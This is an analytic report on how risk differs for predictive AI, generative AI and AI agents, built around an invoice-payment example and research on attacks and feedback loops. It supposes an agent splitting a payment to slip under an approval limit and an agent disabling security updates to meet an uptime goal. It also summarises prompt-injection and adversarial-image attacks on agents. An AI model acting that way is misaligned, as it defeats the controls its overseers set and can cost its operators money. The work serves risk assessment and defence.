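# Static and Dynamic Risk in Agentic AI: What Agents Inherit from Predictive and Generative AI, and What Multi-Agent Systems Add

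## Predictive AI, generative AI and AI agents

Agentic AI commonly refers to systems in which a language model takes actions through other software, receives the results and acts again, with little human involvement between steps. Two other kinds of AI preceded it. Predictive AI turns an input into a label, a score or a forecast. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, code or images, in answer to a prompt. Writers on agents often say that these older systems carry static risk, which an assessor can judge one output at a time, while agents carry dynamic risk, which depends on the whole course of a run. Agent products are recent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 prominent ones, 24 of which were released or given major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

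Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, most simply by multiplying the two. A mistake that costs €40,000 and happens on one invoice in 10,000 has an expected cost of €4 per invoice. A mistake that costs €5 and happens on one invoice in ten has an expected cost of 50 cents per invoice, so the rare mistake is the bigger risk. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments because the stakes differ.

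A system's threat surface is the set of all points at which an attacker or an accident can make it do harm. It is broader than the "attack surface" of computer security, which concerns attackers only, and some of the main sources cover only attacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), for example, deliberately exclude plain inaccuracy from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

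Consider a company that handles a few thousand supplier invoices a month and automates the work in four stages.

### Predictive AI: scoring invoices

In the first stage, the company installs a model that scores each invoice for fraud. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a web page for a planned set of security controls, defines predictive AI as the use of statistics and machine learning on historical data to predict outcomes, trends or behaviours, and gives résumé review and credit underwriting as examples. A developer builds the fraud model from past invoices that auditors have labelled fraudulent or sound, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model then gives each new invoice a score, such as 0.93, and the clerk who makes the payments reviews any invoice that scores above 0.8.

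An attacker who can alter the labelled examples can train the model to pass a particular supplier's fake invoices (poisoning). An attacker who writes the invoice can change its details until the score drops (evasion), and one who can query the model repeatedly can extract information about its training data or the model itself. The model may also make mistakes without an attack, such as scoring an honest invoice 0.85 and a fake one 0.2. Whatever causes a wrong score, a person still makes the payment.

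The term "predictive AI" describes a use more than a type of model. Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can also do predictive work, such as judging the sentiment of a text. A language model that returns a fraud score does the same job as a fraud classifier.

### Generative AI: drafting replies

In the second stage, a large language model (a model trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) drafts replies to suppliers who ask when they will be paid. The software builds a prompt from the company's instructions, the supplier's email and the relevant account records. An employee reads the model's draft and sends it.

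The supplier's email is now part of the threat surface in a way that the invoice was not. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a generative model takes in data and instructions through the same channel, so a third party can place instructions in material that the model is only supposed to read (indirect prompt injection). An attacker might add a line to the email telling the model to include another supplier's bank details, and the draft may contain them if they are in the account records in the prompt. Even without an attacker, the draft may include a "hallucination", such as a promised payment date that appears in no record. The company also did not build the model and probably cannot inspect its training data. Few developers publish key details of their data sources, and in most cases no single organisation controls all the data that goes into such a model.

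The employee who reads the draft can still catch these errors, if she reads it.

### AI agents: paying invoices

In the third stage, the company gives a language model access to its mailbox, ledger and bank, and uses software to run the model in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next prompt. Reid and colleagues define an agent by this loop, so even an elaborate system is not an agent without it.

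An AI agent has four main parts. The model produces plans and selects actions. The harness is the software that turns those outputs into real operations and returns the results to the model. Tools are the operations, such as searching the ledger or sending a payment. Memory carries information from one step, or one day, to the next. Terminology varies. Reid and colleagues call the software that supplies tools and memory the "scaffold" and distinguish it from the harness, while *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) uses "scaffolding" for all the external resources that support the model's planning, memory and tool use.

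Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete information. At step $t$ of the invoice agent's run:

- The world is in some state $S_t$: the true balances, the full ledger, what the supplier really delivered. The agent receives only a partial observation of it, $O_t = \Phi(S_t)$, such as the text of one invoice.
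- Memory changes to $M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$, which combines the old memory with the new observation, the previous plan $Z_{t-1}$ and the feedback $E_{t-1}$ from the last action.
- The model, with parameters $\theta$, generates a plan, $Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t)$. The sign $\sim$ means that the plan is a random draw, so the same invoice can lead to different plans on different days.
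- From the plan and the memory comes an action, $A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$: pay €12,400 to this account.
- The world moves to a new state, $S_{t+1} = \mathrm{Env}(S_t, A_t)$, in which the money is gone and the ledger has a new entry. The next observation comes from that state.

In the scoring and drafting stages, a person performed the last two steps.

Definitions of an AI agent differ. Staufer and colleagues use four criteria rather than choosing among the competing definitions: autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and generality across tasks. They turn these into practical tests, such as whether a system can make at least three tool calls without human help and whether it has write access to a computer. They also restrict their index to general-purpose products, which excludes an agent that only pays invoices. Under Reid and colleagues' loop test,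 that system clearly counts as an agent, and so does a chess engine, even though it does not run on a language model.

AI agents add new points of failure through their tools, the passwords and permissions that come with those tools, their memory, and the harness. A false entry in memory can remain after the invoice that caused it has been processed, and the harness can have bugs like any other software. Early errors can also affect later steps, so a wrong ledger match at step two can produce a wrong payment at step six. The largest change may be that a person no longer has to act on the system's output before it has an effect. Casper and colleagues observe that chatbots often do harm through people who act on their output, whereas an agent can do it directly. A hallucinated bank account that would only be embarrassing in a draft email loses the company money when an agent puts it in a payment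 order. The company can have the harness stop for a person's approval before each payment, but it would then lose much of the labour saving it hoped for.

### Multi-agent systems: dealing with suppliers' agents

In the fourth stage, the suppliers have agents too. When the company's agents query a charge, propose a discount for early payment or agree on a date, they deal with software that belongs to someone else.

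Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. The agents may be linked by a message, a structured request or just a file that both can edit. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents. NIST has a narrower definition, in which the agents work "in concert" and operate cooperatively. The wider definition fits the example better because NIST's, read strictly, would exclude the haggling over discounts, where the company's agents and the supplier's have different goals.

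Multi-agent systems expand the threat surface mostly through the connections between agents. Each incoming message may carry errors or hidden instructions, and its sender may not be the agent it appears to be. Both sides depend on a shared medium, such as a network or a protocol, that neither may control. Some failures arise only from the interaction, so checking each agent alone would miss them. The company also has less power to fix problems, because it can rewrite its own agents but can change a supplier's agent only by persuasion or contract. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an agreed set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

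This last stage was still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and reported that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel were an exception. Agents that dealt with outsiders mostly did narrow jobs under strict limits, such as answering customer queries from a handbook.

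### The three-part account in official work

The division into predictive, generative and agentic systems also shapes government security work, though no two documents use it in quite the same way.

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 has one chapter on predictive AI and one on generative AI. The predictive chapter covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and sorts them by whether the attacker wants to make the system unavailable, corrupt its results or extract private information. The generative chapter covers attacks on the supply chain, attacks by the user through the prompt, and indirect prompt injection. It adds misuse as an attacker's goal, meaning the removal of the developer's restrictions on the model. Two paragraphs near the end of this chapter cover agents. Vassilev and colleagues write that agents can be vulnerable to many of the attacks on generative AI because they rely on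 it to plan and act, and that tools create further risks, such as letting an attacker run arbitrary code. The taxonomy has no section on interacting agents. The closest passage describes malicious emails that cause a model to send copies of them to everyone in the user's address book.

NIST's second project gives agents more coverage, at least in its plans. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an "overlay" adapts it to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until an executive order prompted a name change in October 2026, has five planned cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for developers. Under NIST's January 2026 outline, an organisation that uses several kinds of AI can apply several overlays together, which treats the risks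 as additive (NIST, 2026).

Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, but the January outline moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. When NIST last updated the project page, on October 20, 2026, the newest document there was still the January outline, which covers predictive AI. The volume on agents is planned last, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. NIST's method is to match the attacks in the 2025 taxonomy to controls in the catalogue. The taxonomy has only two paragraphs on agents, so NIST will need to find much of the material for that volume elsewhere.

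The most direct official statement about inheritance is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released on May 1, 2026 by six cyber agencies from the "Five Eyes" countries of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (CISA, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) identifies it as the first Five Eyes cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI. It deals mainly with agents that run on language models, and covers harmful behaviour by the agents as well as attacks on them. The agencies reason that because a language model is the core of such a system, "agents inherit LLM vulnerabilities". Their example is a phishing email with hidden instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They add that the attack surface grows with the system, because each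 component can bring its own weaknesses. Complexity grows too, because a fault in one component can spread to the rest.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, and through the agent's excessive permissions alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal, because a trusted agent did everything.
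- Design and configuration risks include checking permissions once, at start-up, and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that reach a goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent with orders to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates, since updates require restarts. Deception and manipulation by attackers belong here too.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside services, where one agent's false output becomes another's accepted fact.
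- Accountability risks arise when several agents share in a decision, such as approving a payment, and nobody can work out afterwards which of them caused the error.

These scenarios are illustrations, not records of incidents, so they show how the agencies expect harm to happen but not how often it does. The five categories also divide risks differently from the three-part account. Problems between agents appear under privilege, structure and accountability. Adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a classifier err, appear under behaviour, although the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners trace inherited risks to language models and not to predictive AI. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out our company's third stage.

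Casper and colleagues had already made a similar argument in 2025. They wrote that agents are open to many of the risks of the models inside them, including hallucination, bias and leaks of private data, and that they also bring new risks. They traced the new risks to properties that a single agent can have: working from loosely specified goals, affecting the world directly, pursuing an objective and planning over many steps.

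A common claim is that predictive and generative models carry static risk, because each output can be judged by itself, and that agents turn it into dynamic risk, because their actions change what they encounter next. On this view, the threat surface of agentic AI consists of the risks inherited from predictive AI, the risks inherited from generative AI, and the new risks that arise when several agents interact.

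## What static and dynamic risk mean

Static risk is the average harm from a single output, and dynamic risk is the average harm from a whole run.

### Static risk

The company's fraud model is a function $f$ that turns an invoice $x$ into a score $f(x)$. The truth $y$ is that the invoice is either fraudulent or sound. The model's static risk is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

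The loss $\ell$ measures how bad it is to give the score $f(x)$ when the truth is $y$. $D$ is the distribution of invoices that reach the company, including how common fraud is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. Suppose a missed fraud costs €5,000 and a needless review costs €10. If the model misses one fraud and flags 40 honest invoices in every 2,000, its errors cost the company €5,400, or €2.70 per invoice.

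The formula applies when the model does not change and $D$ stays the same whatever the model does. Static risk therefore covers generative as well as predictive AI, including the language model that drafts replies to suppliers, as long as one draft does not affect the emails that come next. In that case, each invented payment date incurs a loss.

### Dynamic risk

An agent's run is a trajectory $\tau = (S_1, A_1, S_2, A_2, \dots, S_T, A_T, S_{T+1})$, in which each action $A_t$ helps to produce the next state of the world. Its dynamic risk is

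$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\big[H(\tau)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the partly random rule that leads from the run so far to the next action. For the paying agent, the policy includes the model, its instructions, its memory and the harness. $H(\tau)$ is the harm done by the complete run, and $p_\pi$ gives the probability of each possible run:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(S_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(A_t \mid h_t)\,p(S_{t+1}\mid S_t, A_t),$$

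where $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done up to step $t$. The $\pi$ factors belong to the agent and the $p$ factors to the world. Because the two alternate, a different agent will meet different situations. An agent that queries a charge gets a reply from the supplier, and one that simply pays never does. *AgentDoG* (2026), a system for diagnosing unsafe runs, uses nearly the same object: a list of actions and observations, with one safety label for the whole list.

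Harm can arise even if every step passes its check. Suppose the harness lets the paying agent spend up to €10,000 at a time without approval. An invoice for €12,400 falls due while the approver is on holiday. The agent confirms that the invoice matches an order and that the ledger shows it as unpaid, but the harness blocks the payment. So the agent makes two payments of €6,200, each under the limit and to the account on file. If the invoice is fake, the company has lost €12,400 that the approver might have saved.

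Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the violations organisations care about typically arise from sequences of actions. In their simplest example, an agent reads a database and then emails an outsider. The agent is permitted to do each, but the two together may leak data. Ordinary access control cannot stop this, because it allows or forbids each type of action regardless of what came before. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it shows how such harm can happen but not how common it is.

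However, whether a step "passes" depends on what the check covers. A check on the running total for each invoice would have blocked the second €6,200. Kaptein and his co-authors propose evaluating each action against the path so far, and note that a few running values are usually enough, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read and whether anyone has given approval. *DreamGuard* (2026) also uses the full history and the proposed action in its guardrail, which is meant to intervene at the first step that would cause a concrete hazard. Step-by-step checking can therefore still work for dynamic risk, but the checks need a record of the run, and someone has to decide beforehand what to record.

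### Three meanings of "dynamic"

People who call agent risk dynamic may mean that harm accumulates, that the agent changes its own situation, or that conditions change after testing. Each of these claims concerns a different part of the formula.

Accumulation concerns $H$. *Safactory* (2026), which covers infrastructure for training agents, describes risk as building up while an agent perceives, decides, acts and receives feedback. Accumulation alone adds little. If an agent overpays by 50 cents on each of 3,000 invoices, and no payment affects the next, the total is 3,000 times the static risk of one payment. The trajectory matters when its total harm differs from the sum of the harms of its steps, as with the split payment.

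Influence concerns the way $p_\pi$ depends on $\pi$. Schneider (2025), in *Generative to Agentic AI*, gives it as one reason that agents are riskier than generative models: they can alter their environment directly. The mathematics predates language-model agents. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that learn a task by copying an expert, and wrote the total cost of a policy over $T$ steps as

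$$J(\pi) = T\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[C_\pi(s)\big].$$

$C_\pi(s)$ is the expected cost of what the policy does in state $s$, and $d_\pi$ is the average distribution of states that the policy brings about. The costs simply add up, with nothing extra for dangerous combinations, but the risk is still dynamic because $d_\pi$ depends on the policy. For example, a program that learns to steer from recordings of a skilled driver has few examples of the view from the edge of the road. Once it drifts there, it has hardly any training to rely on, so another mistake becomes more likely.

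Changes after testing affect the $p$ factors, which are properties of the world. The company may connect a new tool or widen the agent's permissions, or a supplier may replace a helpful clerk with an agent that haggles. The paying agent may not have caused any of these changes, but its test results come from conditions that no longer exist.

The remedies differ too. Accumulation needs checks that keep a record, influence needs tests in which the agent faces the consequences of its own actions, and change after testing needs retesting. The definition of dynamic risk above covers accumulation and influence. Change after testing can make any estimate out of date, including one of static risk.

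### Distribution shift and severity

Machine-learning researchers call any change in the data over time distribution shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates the shift that an algorithm causes from the shift that would happen without it. The paper's example of the second kind is a program that learns to predict car crashes from summer data and is then used in snow. The fraud model has the same kind of problem if a new tax rule changes the layout of every invoice. Its static risk may rise sharply, but it did not cause the change. If fraudsters notice which invoices get through and copy them, the model has helped to cause the shift, and its risk is partly dynamic.

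An algorithm can cause distribution shift that is desirable. Krueger and colleagues note that a good collision alarm makes its own predictions false, because drivers brake in response.

Severity is also separate from whether a risk is static or dynamic. A model that misses a tumour on a scan can kill a patient, yet an assessor can measure its errors one scan at a time. A chess engine's moves shape the positions it will face later, but they hurt nobody. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that an agent acting without review may do harm that is harder to reverse than a chatbot's false statement. Much of that difference, however, is one of severity. A simple program that freezes any account with a high fraud score also acts without review, but its risk is still static if freezing one account has no effect on the transactions that come next.

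### Predictive systems that change their own data

Predictive policing is the hardest case for the idea that predictive AI carries static risk. The software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and the police department sends patrols there. The patrols record the crimes they find, and those records go into the next forecast.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer goes to area A or area B at random, with the probability of each equal to its share of the recorded crime. If the officer finds a crime, it is added to the record, which makes a visit to that area more likely the next day. When both areas have the same true crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the initial records and on luck, and further data never corrects it. When a visit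 finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B, the model ends up sending the officer to B practically every day, though B has only about 52% of the crime.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. How much they help depends on their weight in the data. With the same crime rates, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives A about 46% of patrols if reports and patrol discoveries count equally, which is close to A's 48% share of crime. If reports carry only a tenth of the weight, A gets about 38%. An earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac, which used Oakland drug-crime data and a real forecasting algorithm, also repeatedly sent patrols back to the same neighbourhoods. Both studies relied on models, and neither followed an actual department's patrols over time.

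The forecasting model only returns scores, and comparing a day's scores with a fixed set of records would measure its static risk. The dynamic risk is a property of the larger system of model, officers and records, in which each forecast helps determine the data for the next.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a general form. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their lending example, a bank forecasts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They define the performative risk of a model with parameters $\theta$ as

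$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big],$$

where $Z$ is a case together with its outcome. The difference from static risk is that $\theta$ appears twice. The fixed distribution $D$ has become $D(\theta)$, the distribution that results from putting that particular model to use.

A model can then be the best in two senses. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce.

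Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how far the forecast moves the coin. Let $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.2, and take a case where $X=+1$:

- If there were no feedback, the chance of heads would be 70%, and a model that learned from such data would forecast 70%.
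- Once that model is in use, the true chance rises to 74%. Retraining moves the forecast to 74%, which moves the coin to 74.8%, and so on until both settle at 75%. This is the stable model, with $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)=0.25$.
- The optimal model has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)=\tfrac13$. It forecasts 83% for a coin that then comes up heads 77% of the time. The forecast is wrong, but the exaggeration makes the coin less random, and the average squared error falls from about 0.188 to 0.183.

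Retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no flat stretches) and the data react only mildly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The stable model may also perform poorly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under similar conditions, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can be far apart in general. Optimality is also harder to verify than stability. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that an assessor can confirm that a model is stable by examining it alone, but must compare it with every alternative, on the data each would produce, to confirm that it is optimal.

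Training can lead a model to exploit this kind of feedback without anyone intending it. Krueger and colleagues built a small prediction task in which a bad forecast made later forecasts easier. Models given ordinary training did not learn to exploit this, but they often did when the researchers added an outer procedure that trains several copies and replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. In a simulated news feed, recommenders trained with the same procedure changed users' interests earlier, faster and more than those trained without it.

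Performative risk can be low even when harm is high, because $\ell$ in these examples measures prediction error. If the bank forecasts a default, raises the rate and so causes the default, its forecast was accurate and the customer is worse off. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect the data, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable. To assess the harm, the bank would need something like $H$, which accounts for what happens to the customer.

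### The objection that predictive AI was never static

These results support an objection to the whole contrast, which is that predictive AI was never static and people only assumed it was because that made testing convenient. Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) write in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* that classic machine-learning models typically "remained static after deployment". The parameters of many models did stay fixed, but the world around them could still change. Borrowers adjust their finances to suit a credit score, and drivers crowd onto the road that a navigation app forecasts to be fastest.

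The usual reply is that agents change who closes the feedback loop and how fast. In predictive policing, officers have to drive to the area, find a crime and record it before it can affect a forecast. Each stage takes time and gives somebody a chance to notice a problem. The paying agent's harness closes the loop in seconds. Syed and colleagues build this into their definition of agentic AI, which requires human oversight to be substantially less frequent than the system's actions. The loops also differ in structure. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe basic performative prediction as a Markov decision process without memory, in which the world reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. The paying agent's world does have memory, because after the first €6,200 leaves the account, every later step starts from a lower balance.

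The difference described in the reply is real, but it is one of degree. A news recommender that keeps learning from clicks is predictive AI by most definitions, and it can run its loop without any employee. Predictive policing has memory too, since its records persist. Developers also partly choose how fast an agent's loop runs. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle risk in agent products, found that 7 of 35 participants limited their agents' autonomy by having users confirm, approve or revise actions. It seems fairer to apply "static" and "dynamic" to deployments than to types of AI. A fraud model is close to static if its scores have little effect on future invoices, or if the effect is slow enough for the company to measure the model again before much harm occurs.

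Whether a chatbot that writes code poses static or dynamic risk largely depends on how a person uses it. Abuadbba and colleagues treat such tools as a stage before agents, because a person still runs the commands. Suppose an employee runs a script without reading it, and it deletes the wrong folder. The harm may be severe, but the risk is static because the harm results from one output, which a reviewer could have judged by reading the script. If she then pastes the error message back into the chat, runs the next script unread, and does this twenty times, the chatbot's earlier outputs determine its later inputs, and the risk is dynamic. She is doing the work of a harness, though she is slower than software and may stop when something looks odd. The risk is also dynamic when an employee approves an agent's actions without reading them. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer under time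 pressure may become a rubber stamp, and that the path may already contain a violation by the time a request for approval arrives.

An agent in a sealed sandbox is the opposite case, because nobody intervenes but little can go wrong. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the Beam model issues up to 1,000 commands in a fresh computer environment cut off from the internet. Within a run, the process is fully dynamic, since a file that the agent deletes at command 10 is still missing at command 500. If the operators wipe the sandbox after each run, though, no run affects the next, so an assessor can treat each complete run as one output and average over runs, as with static risk. As long as the seal holds, the harm to the outside world is close to zero. But tests with such resets cannot reveal harm that builds up across runs. Reflection AI notes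 that its tests do not cover persistence, an attacker's ability to keep a foothold in a system.

### What a test before release estimates

To estimate $R(f)$, the company runs the fraud model on 1,000 invoices whose status it knows and averages the losses. If the model gets 20 wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, plus or minus about 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the test invoices and future ones are independent draws from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption).

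Ross and colleagues explain that this assumption fails for agents because an agent's actions affect its later inputs. If the company tests its paying agent on situations from a clerk's old records, it estimates $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{clerk}}}[C_\pi(s)]$, the average cost of the agent's actions in situations that the clerk brought about. It needs the average over $d_\pi$, the distribution of situations that the agent itself brings about. The clerk never split an invoice to get around a limit, so the records contain no half-paid invoices, and the test cannot show what the agent does with one. To address this problem in training, Ross and colleagues let the learner act, collected the states it reached, and had the expert supply the right action for each.

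The equivalent in testing is to let the agent complete whole runs and average $H(\tau)$. This gives a sound estimate of dynamic risk in the test environment if the environment resets between runs, but it can take many runs. Three hundred runs without harm would rule out only harm rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, a company with 3,000 invoices a month could still have 30 harmful runs a month. For the estimate to apply to real use, the test environment must also respond as the real one would, and the real one must then stay the same.

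Reflection AI compared the two approaches on 13 models. In the static test, each model received a prewritten trajectory ending at an unsafe decision point, and an automated judge assessed the model's next message. The test used ten scenarios for each of 11 kinds of harm and repeated each scenario three times. In the dynamic test, another language model played a user who began with a legitimate request and then pursued a harmful goal for up to 15 turns, adapting to the replies. Beam complied with harmful requests in 0.0% of static cases and 14.5% of dynamic ones. Seven other models also scored 0.0% on the static test, so it did not distinguish between eight models whose dynamic scores ranged from 4.4% to 37.0%.

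The comparison shows that a model can score perfectly on fixed situations and still do harm in a longer exchange, but the gap reflects more than the effect of dynamics. The dynamic test added a persistent, malicious user and gave each model many chances to fail, while the static test gave it one per attempt. The scoring was also stricter, since a step towards the harmful goal could count as a failure even if the model later refused. The user model also generated the results of the tool calls, so the runs were simulated.

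The company is also running a live trial in which Beam manages a vending business in its New York office, with spending caps and human approval for bank transfers. Andon Labs, its partner, plans to turn selected moments from the trial into scenarios it can replay many times, partly to compare Beam with other models. All the models would then start from situations that Beam's choices had produced, including any trouble the other models would not have got into themselves.

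## Risks that agents take over from predictive AI

To check whether an agent inherited a failure from its model, a tester can give the model the text or image that the agent received just before failing, with no tools, memory or harness. If the model makes the same mistake, the agent inherited the failure.

A risk of predictive AI can turn up in an agent in three ways:

- It carries over unchanged if it does about as much harm with the agent as without it.
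- It has larger consequences if the model makes the same mistake but the harness acts on it.
- It takes a new form if a familiar attack uses something that exists only because there is an agent, such as its memory or the recordings of its runs. The model alone may then pass the test, since it has no memory to attack.

The test works best for mistakes at a single step. For example, after the payment agent has paid half of a €12,400 invoice, a tester can show the model the ledger and see whether it proposes paying the other half. But the ledger shows a half payment only because the agent has already acted.

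### Whether a language-model agent classifies anything

The paying agent usually contains no fraud classifier, so one may doubt that it inherits anything from predictive AI.

An agent classifies whenever it chooses an action. A fraud model sorts an invoice into "fraudulent" or "sound", and an agent that reads the same invoice sorts it into "pay", "hold" or "ask the supplier". Some web agents work exactly like a classifier. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose software labels every clickable item on a page. The model writes a short answer that includes one of the labels, and the software keeps only the label and the type of action.

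Some agents also use a separate decision model. Jev, developed by TypeSafe, picks from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability for each, and developers can use it to choose tools or route requests. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a banking application that uses Jev to decide whether to approve a $25,000 transfer to a new recipient, and makes the transfer if the answer is yes. They found that an attacker could steer Jev to a chosen answer by adding text to a request. On a similar model whose training they controlled, they also succeeded with backdoors and membership inference, two other standard attacks on predictive AI.

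Still, if every choice counts as a classification, the claim that agents inherit classifiers' risks may be true by definition. The claim is informative only if the methods that work against classifiers also work against agents, which researchers can test. "Inherit" is also a little misleading, because language models are not derived from fraud classifiers. The two share weaknesses that come from learning from data.

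### The same mistakes without a reviewer

Suppose the company processes 100,000 invoices, nearly three years' worth, and 0.1% of them are fraudulent. Its fraud model catches 95% of the frauds and flags 2% of the honest invoices by mistake:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged invoices, or 4.5%, are fraudulent. There are 999 honest invoices for every fraudulent one, so even a low error rate on the honest invoices produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

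A clerk who reviews the flags sees about three each working day. At the earlier prices of €10 for a needless review and €5,000 for a missed fraud, the errors cost €19,980 + €25,000 = €44,980.

Suppose an agent uses the same scores, blocks every flagged invoice and pays the rest. The same five frauds get through, but 1,998 honest invoices go unpaid. If each wrongful block costs €100 in late fees and phone calls, the total is €224,800, five times as much as before, although the model's errors are the same.

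This comparison assumes that the clerk judges every flag correctly. About 21 of every 22 flags are false, so she may get used to clearing them. If she wrongly clears 10 of the 95 frauds, her total rises to €94,980, and the agent is cheaper as long as a wrongful block costs less than about €35.

The company could also have the agent investigate before it blocks an invoice, for instance by looking up the delivery record. This helps only if it brings in new evidence, because a model that rereads the same invoice will probably make the same mistake again.

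### Evasion

Evasion works on images as well as invoices, and the changes to an image can be hard for a person to notice. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a wrong answer and shift each one slightly in the direction that raises that probability.

Han and colleagues applied this method to web agents. Their attacker controls one picture on a page, such as the photo of a product, and wants the agent to choose that product. The attack looks for the change $\delta$ to the picture $v$ that solves

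$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{pages}}\big[-\log P(k \mid \text{page showing } v+\delta)\big].$$

Here $k$ is the label of the attacker's product and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to that label. The limit $\epsilon$ was 16/255, so no colour value could change by more than 16 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Attacks on image classifiers solve nearly the same problem, with a wrong category in place of $k$. The main addition is the average over pages, which is needed because a product's label and neighbours can change each time the page loads, so the altered picture has to work in many layouts.

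Han and colleagues tested 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a copy of a shopping site. They used only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item when it saw the original picture, so every success meant that the attack had changed the agent's choice. The attack succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. With one agent, SeeAct, the altered picture changed the choice in 90.0% of cases, and the agent went on to complete the purchase or booking in 86.9%, so its later steps rarely corrected the error.

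These figures are for a strong attacker with full access to openly available models. An image made to attack one model worked on closely related models in 81% to 94% of cases, but on models from other families in only 5% to 24%. Models with secret weights are therefore probably harder to attack this way. Defences also made the agent less accurate on ordinary tasks. Compressing the images cut the attack's success rate to 75.2% and the agent's accuracy to 89.3%. Random labels cut the attack's success rate to 11.7% on retail tasks, but the agent then got only 15.9% of ordinary tasks right.

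An agent can also do less harm than its model's mistakes would suggest. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, placed altered image patches on web pages to make agents run harmful commands, such as copying a private key or deleting a folder. They tested 600 cases on five openly available models and measured the attack at three points:

- The model's output contained the attacker's command in 84.5% of cases.
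- The agent's software recognised the output as the intended action in 47.0%.
- The harm actually occurred in 20.3%.

With one model, the output contained the command every time, but the harm never occurred. Some agents garbled the command, clicked in the wrong place or went back to the original task. Measuring only the model's output would have overstated the harm about fourfold. The two studies probably differ so much because Han and colleagues' agents were about to click on a product anyway, while Liu and colleagues' attack required agents to open a terminal and type a command unrelated to their task.

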